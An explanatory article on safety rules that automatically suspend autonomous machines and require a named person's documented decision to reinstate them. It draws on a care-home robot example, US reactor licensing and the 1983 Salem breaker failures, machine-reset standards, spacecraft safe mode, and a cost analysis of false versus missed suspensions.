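# Automatic suspension and human-authorised reinstatement of autonomous systems in safety-critical work

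## What does the rule say, and which decisions does it separate?

Automatic suspension with human-authorised reinstatement is a type of safety rule for machines that work for long stretches without a person at the controls. The machine has permission to work within set limits. If it leaves them, it immediately loses some or all of that permission, without anyone having to approve the loss. It regains the permission only when a named person with the authority to decide records the decision and the evidence for it. Similar rules have applied to reactors, factory machinery and spacecraft for decades, and several recent proposals extend them to robots and AI agents.

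### A robot leaves its corridor

Suppose a care home uses a wheeled robot to carry lunch trays from the kitchen to the dining room. (*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a preprint based partly on a draft permit scheme called Levels of Earned Autonomy, works through a similar meal round.) The home has approved the robot only to carry meals along one corridor, in daytime, at walking pace. One day a cleaner wedges open the fire door at the end of the corridor. The route planner finds a shorter path through the doorway, and the robot drives into the dementia wing, where nobody has assessed it.

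Those conditions of place, hours, speed and task make up the robot's operational design domain (ODD), a term from automated driving. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the European Commission's approval rules for driverless vehicles, defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a system is "specifically designed to function". SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. In the care home, the ODD covers only conditions for which the robot is both designed and approved. A robot that enters the dementia wing therefore breaches the limits the home agreed to, even if it is able to drive there and gets down the whole hallway without touching anything.

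A software monitor, ideally separate from the planner, detects when the robot has left the approved floor by comparing its estimated position with a map of that floor. It can do this by computing the distance from the robot to the nearest point of the approved area, which is zero when the robot is inside. In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt (2026) propose the same measure for a robot's whole condition, but concede that no single number captures it in practice.

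The monitor also needs a margin, because position estimates jitter, and probably a waiting time. SAE International's taxonomy notes that a passing change in conditions is not necessarily an exit from the ODD. A car that depends on lane markings may use other means to get through a short stretch where they are worn, then ask its user to take over at a longer one. But with a two-second wait, a robot moving at 0.8 metres a second is at least 1.6 metres past the door before the monitor acts.

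Once the breach has lasted long enough, the monitor records a non-conformance flag, which is a finding that the robot has left its approved limits, with the time, the position and the limit it breached. The robot also takes a protective action, its physical response to the breach. In this case it slows, rolls clear of the fire door and stops by the wall. It also loses its permission to make deliveries, which is the automatic suspension. A carer comes for the trays. Later the facilities manager, whom the home has named as responsible for the robot, finds out what happened and decides whether it may go back to work.

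Drawn as a state machine, the episode needs three columns of state, because the record, the motion and the permission do not change together.

| Stage | Record | Motion | Permission | What moves the case on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal round | No open flag | Driving | Full | Robot crosses the boundary |
| Detection | No open flag yet | Driving | Full | Breach outlasts the waiting time |
| Flag | Flag opened | Driving | Full | Rule fires, with no person involved |
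| Protective action | Flag open | Slowing, then stopping by the wall | Only to reach a safe stop | Robot comes to rest |
| Suspension | Flag open | Stationary | None | Manager takes up the case |
| Investigation | Findings added | Stationary, or pushed by hand | None | Manager reaches a decision |
| Authorisation | Signed decision added | Stationary | Restored, in full or in part | Staff start the next round |
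| Resumption | Flag closed | Driving | As the decision sets it | A new breach starts the sequence again |

The table has no transition that lifts a suspension automatically when its cause is gone. Suppose the carer takes the trays and then pushes the robot back into its corridor. The robot's distance to the approved area is zero again, but its permission stays withdrawn. Only the manager's signed decision can end the suspension, and if the manager refuses to sign, the robot stays out of service.

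The manager's investigation could find one of several causes. The planner's map may not have shown the fire door. The map may have been correct, but the planner should never have treated an open door as a route. Or the monitor may have been wrong because the home approved the wing last week and nobody updated the boundary. The suspension looks the same in each case but the remedy differs, so a signature alone is not much use. The signature becomes a documented human authorisation when the manager also states which explanation she accepted, on what evidence, and what the robot may now do.

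### Record, motion and permission

The flag, the protective action and the suspension can each occur alone. People tend to treat them as one event, partly because in a dramatic case all three happen within a second or two.

Under Levels of Earned Autonomy, as Eide and Holt describe it, a near-miss suspends a robot, while a procedural slip without injury is logged and counts against it. For example, a robot that crosses its boundary by a hand's breadth while passing a wheelchair might only be flagged. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2022), which covers cars that keep their own lane at up to 60 km/h, also treats response and recording separately, with different chapters for the safe response to a failure and for the on-board store of "occurrences".

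Protective action without suspension is even more ordinary. When a resident steps out of a doorway, the robot brakes, waits, and drives on. This is not a breach, because the home approved the robot to brake for residents.

The robot can also lose its permission while it is on its charger. If a self-check at night finds a failing distance sensor, no round is under way to stop, but the robot does not start its morning round. Similarly, under the United Nations regulation, when the lane-keeping system can no longer meet the requirements, "it shall not be possible to activate the system".

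In *ARC-2*, Eide and Holt separate withdrawing a robot's permission from stopping it, because stopping a robot halfway through moving a patient could injure the patient. A robot may therefore still be moving after it has lost its permission. Eide and Holt also keep the raw log separate from the current state of permission. If the monitor was wrong about the dementia wing, the manager can restore the permission the same afternoon, but she should keep the flag in the log and add an entry explaining it.

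In automated driving, protective actions aim to reach a minimal risk condition, which the European Commission defines as a stable and stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The manoeuvre used to reach it is called a minimal risk manoeuvre. Despite the name, the definition requires only that the risk be reduced, and the size of the reduction depends on what still works. SAE International lists stopping in the current lane, moving out of traffic before stopping, and returning automatically to the depot as possible ways to reach this condition.

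The state diagram in ISO's (2024) standard for these manoeuvres covers the active system, the start of the manoeuvre, the minimal risk condition, a sustained standstill and manual driving. These states all describe the vehicle's motion or who is driving, so the diagram does not show whether the vehicle may go out again the next day.

The vocabulary is not quite settled. The UN's vehicle forum adopted its first regulation for fully driverless systems only on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A related draft amendment, listed by GlobalAutoRegs as *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)*, changes "minimal risk manoeuvre" in two rows of a table to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", which is clumsier but arguably more accurate.

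One provision in the European Commission's regulation distinguishes moving a vehicle from returning it to service. Once a vehicle has stopped after a minimal risk manoeuvre, an operator on board may ask it to move to a better spot nearby at no more than 6 km/h. A remote operator may do the same if it is safe. The vehicle drives itself there, but the request covers only that short move. Similarly, a carer who asks the care-home robot to move away from a fire exit has not reinstated it.

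Protection engineers have an older set of words for similar events. A trip is an automatic shutdown or stop by a protection system. (The driving standards also use "trip" for a vehicle's journey.) A latch keeps the trip in force after its trigger has cleared, and a reset releases the latch. A household circuit breaker has all three. A faulty kettle trips it, and the power stays off after the kettle is unplugged until someone lifts the lever. Some electric motors have a thermal cut-out that trips without a latch, so it closes again by itself once the motor cools.

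The household breaker resembles the rule in the care home because its latch keeps the power off until a person lifts the lever. It falls short of the rule because anyone in the house can lift the lever, with or without a reason, and nobody records it. The person may not even know why the power went off.

### Automatic or human, in and out

The designer of a suspension chooses whether it begins automatically or by a person's decision, and whether it ends automatically or by a person's decision. The same robot could use any of the four resulting designs.

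| | Automatic exit | Human exit |
|---|---|---|
| **Automatic entry** | The robot loses permission to drive when its position estimate degrades and regains it when the estimate recovers. | The robot crosses the fire door, the rule suspends it, and the manager signs it back into service. |
| **Human entry** | A nurse pauses deliveries during an emergency, and the pause lapses after an hour. | A carer withdraws the robot after a complaint, and the manager returns it to work. |

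The asymmetric rule combines automatic entry with human exit, so a system loses authority automatically and regains it only when a person decides it should. Eide and Holt adopt this rule in *ARC-2* and call it an asymmetry principle. All the other designs exist for good reasons. For instance, the European Commission's regulation allows an operator to deactivate a driving system and later re-initialise it, which is human entry and human exit.

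The carer can still halt the robot whenever she likes, but the robot's automatic suspension need not wait for her. A home can therefore add as many ways for people to suspend the robot as it wants, and the rule stays asymmetric. The rule stops being asymmetric if there is even one automatic way out of suspension. If switching the robot off and on again clears the suspension, the robot has an automatic exit, whatever the operating manual requires of the manager.

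One machine can also follow different designs for different breaches. Requiring a signature each time the position estimate fluctuates would be tedious, but letting the robot resume work on its own after driving into an unassessed wing would be rash. Much of the practical effect of an asymmetric rule depends on where someone draws the line between mild and serious breaches, because the mild ones never reach the manager.

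### Which human, deciding what

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), which covers robots in power, water and transport systems, sorts human oversight by what the person does. A human in the loop must approve an action before the system carries it out. A human on the loop supervises a system that runs by itself and can interrupt it or take over. A human in command sets the system's goals and limits. In the care home, a nurse who taps "yes" before the robot enters a bedroom is in the loop, and a carer who watches its position on a screen, with a stop button within reach, is on the loop. The director who chose the corridor and the hours is in command.

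The manager who signs the robot back into service decides whether the machine is fit to work, rather than whether to allow one of its actions. She decides after a breach, with time to look at evidence. Sharma and Pursiainen list "service restoration" as work for a human in the loop, but the service there seems to be the infrastructure's own, such as the power supply, so the human approves a step in the repair and doesn't judge the machine's fitness.

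Telling a stopped vehicle to proceed is a smaller decision than the manager's decision to reinstate a system, though the two can look alike. SAE International describes a driverless vehicle that stops for an object in its lane. A remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag, and tells the vehicle to proceed. The vehicle stopped automatically and a person released it, as under the asymmetric rule, but the assistant judged only the bag. The vehicle's permission to operate never lapsed, and nobody asked whether its sensors should have recognised the bag. If it stopped for bags forty times in a week, someone would have to make a decision about the vehicle itself, which would be the same kind of decision as the manager's.

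A practical way to tell these decisions apart is to ask what happens when the person does nothing. If the nurse ignores the request, the robot waits outside the bedroom. If the carer looks away from her screen, the robot carries on, rightly or wrongly. If the manager never opens the file, the robot stays by the wall. (Designers can choose what happens when nobody responds. Under the United Nations regulation, the car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver ignores its request to take over.) A machine therefore keeps running when its supervisor neglects it, but stays idle when the authorising manager does. The pressures on the two are also likely to differ, because a home that is short of staff at lunchtime will chase the manager for her signature, while nobody chases the carer to press her stop button.

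Critics object that automatic suspension, because it involves no judgement, may be triggered by mistake or may itself cause harm. Another objection is that the people who authorise reinstatement may act slowly or carelessly, or that people may bypass the procedure.

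## How do reactors, machines and spacecraft handle trips and restarts?

Under the asymmetric rule, automatic suspension works in much the same way in reactors, factory machines and spacecraft, but human-authorised reinstatement varies a good deal. The decision to restart belongs to a government commission, a plant manager, a machine operator or a team of engineers several light-hours away, depending on the industry and the seriousness of the breach.

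### What a reactor licence requires

American nuclear law has the strictest version, in section 50.36 of the federal energy regulations, first published in 1968 and amended many times since. eCFR's *Technical specifications* gives the current wording. Each reactor's licence contains safety limits, which are limits on important process variables (coolant pressure, for example) that protect the physical barriers holding in the radioactivity. If the reactor exceeds one, the licensee (the company that holds the licence) must shut it down, notify the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), review the event, and record the cause and the basis for its corrective action. The licensee shuts the reactor down itself, but operation "must not be resumed until authorized by the Commission."

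This is a documented human authorisation in the full sense. Unlike in the care home, an outside body makes the decision, using evidence the company gathers, so the people who lose money while the plant is idle cannot approve its restart themselves.

A reactor should almost never reach that point, because its automatic protection acts earlier. The regulation requires trip settings at which automatic action "will correct the abnormal situation before a safety limit is exceeded". If the pressure limit were 100 units, the trip might be set at 90. If the reactor trips at 90 and the pressure never reaches 100, the protection has worked as intended. The company then decides whether to restart the reactor, because section 50.36 does not require the Commission's permission.

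The licence also sets limiting conditions for operation, which list the minimum equipment that must be working. If a required pump fails, the licensee must shut down the reactor or follow a remedy that the licence allows until the plant meets the condition again. The restriction ends once the pump works, and in this case the regulation requires no authorisation to return to normal operation.

A reactor licence specifies in advance, for each variable, which breaches go to the Commission for a decision. Most problems at a plant never reach the Commission.

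If the licensee discovers that the automatic protection itself does not work, it must notify the Commission, record a review and take "appropriate action", which may include a shutdown. However, that clause does not mention the Commission authorising a restart. This seems lenient, since broken protection could let a reactor run past a safety limit.

Section 50.36 governs the licensee. IEEE 603, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, covers the design of the protection system. Under IEEE 603, a protective action must run to completion once started, and an operator must act deliberately to return the system to normal. The system therefore cannot return to normal on its own because a reading has improved.

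Heil (1986) recounts in *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action* that, during the ballot on the 1980 edition, it was unclear whether the requirement for deliberate operator action ruled out control actions such as the automatic termination of a system's operation. The drafters changed the text to clarify the distinction. For example, an emergency pump might stop when a vessel is full and start again when the level drops. This cycling regulates the water during the emergency, but a person still has to end the emergency.

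### Salem, February 1983

The Salem plant in New Jersey is the best-known case of a restart decision that went wrong, and the failure was as much human as mechanical. NRC's *LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, a later analysis of two events at the plant's Unit 1, explains how the reactor was meant to trip. Electric power, supplied through two circuit breakers in series, held the control rods above the core. If either breaker opened, the rods dropped into the core and shut the reactor down.

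Each breaker had two devices that could open it. The undervoltage attachment opened the breaker when its coil lost power, and the shunt coil opened it when the coil received power. An automatic trip signal went only to the undervoltage attachment, but an operator's manual trip activated both devices.

The plant's breakers had failed before. Dircks (1983), in *Salem Restart Status Report*, told the NRC's commissioners that a breaker on the plant's other reactor had failed a test in August 1982, and that another had failed to open during a real trip on 6 January 1983. The company blamed dirt and corrosion. A representative of the manufacturer, Westinghouse, supervised the cleaning and lubrication of the attachments on Unit 1 as well. But the company had no maintenance procedure for these breakers, and it classed the job as unrelated to safety in its work orders, so its quality assurance staff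 never checked it.

On 22 February, Unit 1 was starting up and had reached 20 per cent power when it lost an electrical supply. Many alarms went off, and the water in the steam generators fell quickly. The shift supervisor ordered a manual trip. The operator accidentally pulled the handle off the switch, put it back, and tripped the reactor. About three seconds before the manual trip, the automatic protection system had also signalled a trip, but neither breaker had opened.

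Because the two came so close together, the staff took the event for an ordinary manual trip. NRC's *Licensee Event Report* (1983) records that they investigated why the operators had needed to trip the reactor, but they missed the failure of the breakers. The plant computer's printout of the sequence of events contained the evidence, but nobody had read it closely enough. According to *Fission Stories #106* by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, workers restarted the reactor without realising that the breakers had failed.

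Three days later the reactor was starting up again, at 12 per cent power, when the water level in a steam generator fell too low. The protection system sent a trip signal and both breakers stuck again. This time the operators took 25 seconds to trip the reactor by hand, and about half an hour to recognise that the automatic system had failed.

Dircks reports that the operators neither understood nor trusted the positive indications of the failure in front of them, and that those the NRC interviewed could not say whether one red light meant that the system had demanded a trip or that a trip had happened. In tests that March, signals shorter than ten milliseconds could light the trip alarm without lasting long enough to lock in a trip. The latch was working as designed, but the possibility of an alarm without a trip gave operators a reason to check before acting.

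On 26 February an NRC team arrived and began asking questions. The company went back to the printout, and only then found that the breakers had also failed on the 22nd.

The later NRC analysis put the chance of core damage at 2.3 in 1,000 for each event, or about one in 430. The figure is rough because it rests on a default assumption that operators fail to trip a reactor by hand one time in ten, and because the analysts used a general model even though the low power on the 25th may have eased the demands on the cooling and relief systems. A similar failure at higher power could have been worse. In the NRC staff's analysis of the worst transient, a complete loss of feedwater, operators who had failed to trip the reactor would have had about a minute and a half to trip the turbine before the pressure exceeded design limits.

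Salem roughly followed an asymmetric rule on 22 February, in that the reactor stopped and was restarted only after people had reviewed the trip. But the company had no formal procedure for such reviews, and its staff looked into why the operators had stopped the reactor but did not check whether the protection system had worked. The care-home equivalent would be a manager who signs the robot back into service because a carer stopped it in time, and never learns that the robot's own boundary monitor had failed.

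### What a restart decision had to contain afterwards

The NRC's Commission made the next restart decision itself instead of leaving it to the company, although the present wording of section 50.36 would not by itself require the Commission's approval after a failure of the automatic protection. It allowed the restart only after what the NRC later called "a careful examination of the events". A later NRC manual chapter describes a standing procedure for such cases. A senior regional official can set up an oversight panel for the plant, and the NRC can issue an order or a letter listing what the licensee must do to get approval to restart. The NRC can therefore take over a restart decision when it no longer trusts the people who would normally make it.

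The staff divided the work at Salem into the NRC's conditions for startup and actions that could follow later. The conditions in Dircks's report show how much evidence one restart can involve. The company replaced the undervoltage attachments on Unit 1. The manufacturer tested each new one 25 times, and the plant's staff tested it ten more times after fitting it. The force needed to trip a breaker had to be no more than 31 ounces (one of the breakers had needed 38).

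The operators also had to retrain. The NRC staff sampled five of their examination papers and found that only one trainee had correctly listed the seven steps for tripping the reactor by hand, so the staff asked for practice in the control room until each trainee could perform them.

The company also wrote a procedure for reviewing trips. Two qualified shift supervisors fill in a form on the state of the plant before the event, the equipment out of service, and any alarms that sounded unexpectedly or failed to sound when they should have. They attach the computer printout and the recorder charts. If the review clearly shows the cause, and shows that all equipment worked as designed, the operations manager may authorise a restart. If either point is in doubt, a station committee reviews an investigation, and the general manager then decides whether to restart.

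The NRC staff asked why the general manager should not decide every time, since he was responsible for the whole plant. The company answered that he or his assistant would hear of every event and could redirect the operations manager. The staff accepted this but worried that shift supervisors might not be able to read the printouts. The company agreed that a supervisor who knew the computer and the expected response times of the equipment would read the printout after every trip, before restart. This change to the review is the most relevant to what went wrong on 22 February.

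In July 1983 the NRC extended these lessons to the whole industry by sending *Required Actions Based on Generic Implications of Salem ATWS Events* (Generic Letter 83-28) to every American company operating or building a power reactor. (ATWS stands for "anticipated transient without scram", an upset in the plant during which the reactor fails to shut down rapidly.) The letter called for review programmes to ensure that the causes of an unscheduled shutdown, and the response of the safety equipment, "are fully understood prior to plant restart". Companies with operating reactors had 120 days to report under oath on how far they complied. They could decline an item if they gave a safety basis.

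The letter also called for a hardware change on reactors with breakers like Salem's, so that the automatic trip signal would operate the shunt coil as well as the undervoltage attachment. A sticking attachment alone would then no longer prevent an automatic trip, even after a careless review of the previous one.

NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report for Generic Letter 83-28, Item 1.1*, which assesses Salem's answer, sets out the guidelines that the NRC's reviewers used. They had built these from the best features of the companies' own replies. Before anyone authorises a restart, the review team should have done the following:

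- found the root cause and the sequence of events;
- seen to it that staff corrected the cause in the near term;
- checked that the major safety systems responded within their limits;
- found no new safety concern, such as a fault that recurs much more often than expected.

Under the guidelines, the team should have at least two people. Its leader should be a manager at shift supervisor level or above who holds, or has held, a senior operator's licence. The other should be a shift technical adviser or an engineer trained in analysing such events. Both must agree to a restart, and either can keep the reactor shut down until an independent committee has reviewed the trip. The plant must also preserve the physical evidence the committee would need.

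"Fully understood" is somewhat less strict in practice than it sounds. If the team cannot find the root cause, the guidelines send the case to the independent committee but do not forbid a restart. A petitioner named Doherty later asked the NRC for a binding rule against restarting a reactor before someone had found the cause of its trip. Public Service Company of Colorado (1986), a utility, opposed the petition, arguing that the NRC and the licensees had already done enough. Some faults leave no trace and never recur, so under an absolute rule a plant that suffered one could stay shut indefinitely. The committee is a compromise for such cases. It puts the decision before people who did not run the plant during the event, though they may not find the cause either.

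### Reset and start on the factory floor

In a factory, the person standing at the machine often decides whether to restart it, and the decision can take seconds. ISO 13849-1 is the main international standard for the safety functions of machine controls. It requires that when a safeguard such as a light curtain or a gate switch stops a machine, the machine stays stopped until conditions are safe for a restart. Where the risk assessment requires it, a person must confirm that conditions are safe with a separate, deliberate manual reset.

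The reset must only make the controls ready for a separate start command from the operator, without setting the machine in motion. It must have no effect unless the safety functions are working. The reset button belongs outside the danger zone, in a spot where the person pressing it can see that nobody is inside.

Reset and start are kept separate to prevent accidents like the following. A fitter steps into a robot cell to free a jammed part, and the gate swings shut behind him. A colleague sees a closed gate and a fault lamp, and presses reset. If the reset also started the robot, it could hit the fitter before either of them understood what had happened. With a separate start button, the reset only restores what the care home example called permission, and the robot stays still until someone presses start. This gives the colleague another chance to look through the fence and the fitter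 a few more seconds to shout.

ISO 13849-1 does not require a manual reset in every case. For example, a light curtain might guard a small press with too little space for anyone to stand between the curtain and the tool. Nobody can be inside once the operator's hand leaves the beam, so a risk assessment may allow the stop to clear automatically. If a person could walk through the curtain and stand unseen behind it, a clear beam would not show that the area was empty, and someone would have to check.

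ISO 13850 sets a stricter rule for emergency stops. The stop command stays in force until a person releases it by hand at the device where it was given, and the release may only permit a restart, not cause one. A worker who wants to restart the line therefore has to walk to the button a colleague pressed, and will often find the colleague there, or at least the reason for the stop.

Neither reset rule requires a named person or a written decision, so resetting a machine is like resetting a household circuit breaker. That is defensible where the hazard is in plain view, because the worker mainly needs to know whether anyone is near the moving parts, and he can see that for himself. Nobody can tell by looking at a reactor whether its breakers will open next time. A written form adds less when the person pressing the button can easily see the evidence. But a visual check is not enough for a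 machine that stops for the same reason every day, and the reset rules make nobody responsible for noticing the pattern.

Chemical plants and refineries are more like reactors, because much of what matters happens inside pipes and vessels. Their standard, IEC 61511, covers safety instrumented systems, which are sets of sensors, logic and valves that bring a process to a safe state when the normal controls have not kept it within limits. The system must then hold the process in that state until someone initiates a reset, unless the safety requirements specification sets a different rule. This design document describes each safety function, including how it resets.

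A gas-fired furnace shows why the latch is the default. If the flame goes out, the system closes the fuel valve. Without a latch, a flickering signal from the flame sensor could reopen the valve and let unburnt gas into a hot chamber, where it might explode. The latch keeps the valve closed until the operators have cleared the gas and are ready to relight the burner.

Automatic restart suits simpler cases. A pump that stops when its supply tank runs low might safely start again when the tank refills, as long as nobody is working on the pump. Under IEC 61511 the plant's designers may allow this only if they write it into the specification. They therefore decide, perhaps years before any trip, whether a person will have a say in the restart. If they give no direction, the process stays stopped, which is the cautious default.

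### Spacecraft that wait for instructions

A spacecraft far from Earth has to protect itself, because its controllers may not hear of a fault for hours. When its onboard software detects a serious problem, the spacecraft typically enters safe mode. It stops its scientific work, switches off what it does not need, maintains power and radio contact, and waits for instructions. Engineers on the ground use its data to work out what went wrong, then send the commands that return it to normal work. This arrangement exists for practical reasons rather than to satisfy a regulator. Controllers are too far away to approve the switch to safe mode in time, but the spacecraft can usually wait for their approval to resume work, because it can coast through empty space in safe mode for days without harm.

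On 4 July 2015, ten days before NASA's New Horizons probe was due to fly past Pluto, controllers lost contact with it for about 80 minutes. Its main computer had overloaded while compressing images and writing the flyby commands into memory at the same time. The onboard software switched to the backup computer, put the spacecraft into safe mode and re-established contact with Earth.

Radio signals took about four and a half hours each way, so the engineers waited about nine hours for any reply. They traced the fault to the timing of the two jobs and found nothing wrong with the hardware. They also established that the spacecraft would not have to repeat that combination before the flyby. They restored the normal configuration, reloaded the flyby commands, and returned the spacecraft to scientific work on 7 July, giving up the observations it had missed in the meantime.

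This was a reinstatement in much the same sense as the care-home manager's, but it had a hard deadline because a longer inquiry could have run past the Pluto flyby.

The same response on 14 July, the day of the flyby, would have defeated the mission's main purpose. New Horizons was moving at roughly 14 kilometres a second relative to Pluto and could not turn back. In the nine hours it took to exchange one message with Earth, it would have travelled about 450,000 kilometres. The team therefore changed the fault rules for the days around the encounter, so that after a fault the spacecraft would correct what it could and rejoin its planned sequence instead of stopping to wait for instructions.

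Missions suspend safe mode for similar reasons when a spacecraft brakes into orbit around a planet. The engine must fire at a set time for a set period, and a spacecraft that shuts it down to wait for instructions may miss the planet permanently. A lander descending through an atmosphere is even less able to wait, because it has no stable state to hold until engineers reply.

In these phases, the engineers remove the stop and the wait, but the onboard software can still respond to a fault by restarting a computer or switching to a backup. The team makes the human decision in advance, when it reviews the sequence and agrees that, for a certain number of hours, carrying on will be safer than stopping. That agreement covers only the faults the team has thought of, whereas an ordinary safe mode gives engineers time to deal with a fault that nobody foresaw.

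The table compares these arrangements.

| System and event | Who or what trips it | Who may restart it | Record required |
|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor exceeds a safety limit | Automatic protection, or the licensee if that fails | The NRC | The cause and the basis for corrective action, with a report to the NRC |
| Reactor trips without exceeding a limit (Salem's procedure after the 1983 events) | Automatic protection or an operator | Operations manager, or the general manager after a committee review if doubts remain | Review form with the computer printout and recorder charts |
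| Reactor lacks required equipment | The licensee, unless the licence allows another remedy | The licensee, once the plant meets the condition | An event report where the regulations call for one, otherwise what the licence specifies |
| Safeguard stops a factory machine | Gate switch, light curtain or similar device | Person at the machine, by a reset and then a start; the reset may be automatic if the risk assessment allows | None under the reset rule |
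| Emergency stop | Anyone who presses the button | Person who releases that button and then starts the machine | None under the reset rule |
| Process plant reaches a dangerous condition | Safety instrumented system | Operator who resets it, unless the specification directs otherwise | The specification must describe the reset in advance |
| Spacecraft enters safe mode | Onboard software | Mission engineers, by radio command | No common rule; the mission team sets its own |
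| Spacecraft develops a fault in a critical phase | Onboard software responds without stopping the sequence | No restart decision; the sequence continues | No common rule; the team agrees the sequence beforehand |

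## Why should a flag or suspension not wait for human approval?

Most of the systems in the table above can stop without anyone's approval. Four arguments support the same design for robots. People may be too slow to approve a stop. A suspended robot can go back to work, but an injured person may never recover. The people who would have to approve a stop often bear its cost. And limits fixed in advance leave less room for excuses when a stop is due.

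### Too slow for what?

In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 fighter passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and his aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how his instructor, flying nearby, radioed him to recover at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet but got no response. At about the third call, an automatic collision-avoidance system rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

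This is a good argument for automatic action, but a weaker argument against requiring human approval than it first appears. The instructor recognised the danger before the system acted, so he could probably have approved the action in time. He was watching one aircraft and knew what a dive looked like. A supervisor responsible for forty robots, however, has to notice the request, find the right camera and work out what it shows. If that takes five minutes, a robot moving at 0.8 metres a second can travel 240 metres before the supervisor responds.

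On the road, even a watchful supervisor may not have time to approve a suspension. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) tests alarms meant to predict when a driver will take over from the automation. At a setting that produced false alarms in 2.3% of the comparison windows, the alarms predicted 102 of 308 takeovers, with a median warning of one second.

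The need for speed mainly justifies the protective action, though. Once the care-home robot has stopped by the wall, the manager can take an hour to decide whether to withdraw its permission without causing harm, provided the robot stays where it is. But a robot that stays there until someone decides is already suspended in practice. The only real alternative is to let it drive on through the dementia wing before the manager has decided.

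The argument from speed also doesn't apply to a robot whose self-check finds a failing sensor overnight, because the manager has until breakfast to decide. The case for suspending that robot automatically has to rest on the other arguments.

### The cost of each mistake

Eide and Holt defend automatic contraction of a robot's authority as "conservative and recoverable", and argue that expanding it on a misleading measurement is neither. They are right that contraction is the safer change to automate. But by the time a wrongful suspension is reversed, lunch is late and a carer has spent an hour pushing trolleys, and in some jobs the stop itself can injure someone. So whether to suspend without waiting for approval depends on how the harm from a false suspension compares with the harm from leaving a faulty robot at work.

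Let p be the probability that the fault is real, given that the monitor has raised an alarm. Let F be the cost of suspending a healthy robot, and M the expected cost of leaving a faulty one running. Suspension is a mistake only if the robot is healthy, so on average it costs (1 − p) × F. Leaving the robot at work is a mistake only if the fault is real, so on average it costs p × M. Suspension is the cheaper choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to:

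p > F / (F + M)

If a false suspension costs $2,000 and a missed fault costs $2,000,000, the threshold is 2,000 / 2,002,000, or about 0.1%. The home should suspend the robot even if 99 out of 100 such alarms are false.

The result depends heavily on M, which is the average cost of a missed fault, not the worst-case cost. If an injury costs $2,000,000 but only one missed fault in a hundred injures anyone, M is $20,000 and the threshold rises to about 9%. The rule also assumes that suspending a faulty robot prevents the harm, which it won't if the alarm comes too late.

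A flag disrupts work much less than a suspension, perhaps taking a few minutes of somebody's time. So even a low probability of a real fault is almost always enough to justify recording the flag without waiting for approval.

### A thousand robots

Suppose a company runs 1,000 robots for 20 hours a day, or 20,000 robot-hours. A real fault occurs on average once per 10,000 robot-hours, so the fleet has two a day. The monitor detects 99% of them, or 1.98 a day. It also raises one false alarm per 1,000 robot-hours, or 20 a day. The company gets about 22 flags a day, and about 9% of them concern a real fault.

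Each flag is about ninety times as likely to be real as the 0.1% threshold requires, so suspension is clearly right under the rule. Each day, the 20 false suspensions cost $40,000, while the 1.98 correct ones avert almost $4 million of expected harm. Yet in nine out of ten reviews, the suspended robot will be healthy.

The answer changes as F rises. The table keeps M at $2,000,000 and the probability that a flag is real at 9%.

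| Cost of one false suspension (F) | Threshold | False suspensions cost, per day | Suspend on a flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 0.1% | $40,000 | Yes |
| $20,000 | 1% | $400,000 | Yes |
| $200,000 | 9.1% | $4,000,000 | No, by a narrow margin |
| $2,000,000 | 50% | $40,000,000 | No |

The break-even point is $198,000. Few single delivery robots are worth that much for an afternoon, but F can grow quickly if a suspension spreads. If one flag stopped every robot running the same software, a false alarm would cost 1,000 times $2,000, and the company would need to think the fault at least as likely real as not. (If the other robots probably share the fault, M rises too, and the threshold comes back down.)

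In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) derive a closely related rule for robot arms and test it in simulation, where F is large relative to M. When a monitor raises an alarm, the arm stops, resets and starts the task again. They assign a penalty of 1 to a reset and 0.1 to a typical successful attempt. Every failure in their data is an attempt that runs out of time, so a missed failure only wastes some time.

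Their figures for one of the two robot controllers imply that a false stop causes a loss equal to about 1.24 resets, while a correct one saves only about 0.09. Stopping is therefore worthwhile only if an alarm has more than about a 93% chance of being correct. Roughly two-thirds of the monitor's alarms were correct, and acting on them was still worse than never intervening. In the thousand-robot example, acting on alarms is worthwhile even though only 9% are correct.

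Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate the share of successful attempts that a monitor can interrupt before it causes a net loss. For that controller the limit was 1.01%, and the monitor interrupted 7.25%. For the other it was 0.45%, and the monitor interrupted 7.04%. Even with a detector that caught every failure instantly, the limit would have been only 2.0 to 3.3%. They also tried a less disruptive response to the same alarms, a short scripted recovery instead of a full reset. This cut the net loss by a factor of between 3 and 13, but not enough to show a gain over leaving the robots alone. Their model includes no injuries, so the result does not carry over to a care home, but it does show that a designer can improve a poor suspension rule by making the response less disruptive as well as by improving the monitor.

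### Approval by the person who pays

Suppose that a manager must approve each suspension, and that she answers for the deliveries. She bears the whole $2,000 cost of a false suspension, in overtime and complaints, but most of the cost of an injury falls on the resident. If she feels one hundredth of it, M is $20,000 for her, and her threshold is 9.1%. Each flag is 9.0% likely to be real, so she would leave all 22 robots running, including the two faulty ones, even if she is careful and honest.

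One hundredth is an invented figure, and conscience or fear of a lawsuit would make many managers more cautious. But a company cannot know in advance which managers will be more cautious, or whether they will stay that way when half the kitchen staff are ill.

The manager may also learn the wrong lesson from experience, because she will be right nine times in ten if she dismisses every flag as "probably nothing". Each explanation can be reasonable on its own, such as a wet floor, a wheelchair blocking the corridor or a sensor that always plays up in low sun. At Salem, staff blamed the earlier breaker failures on dirt, which was also plausible. People who set a limit months earlier, with no lunch round waiting, are less likely to be swayed by such explanations.

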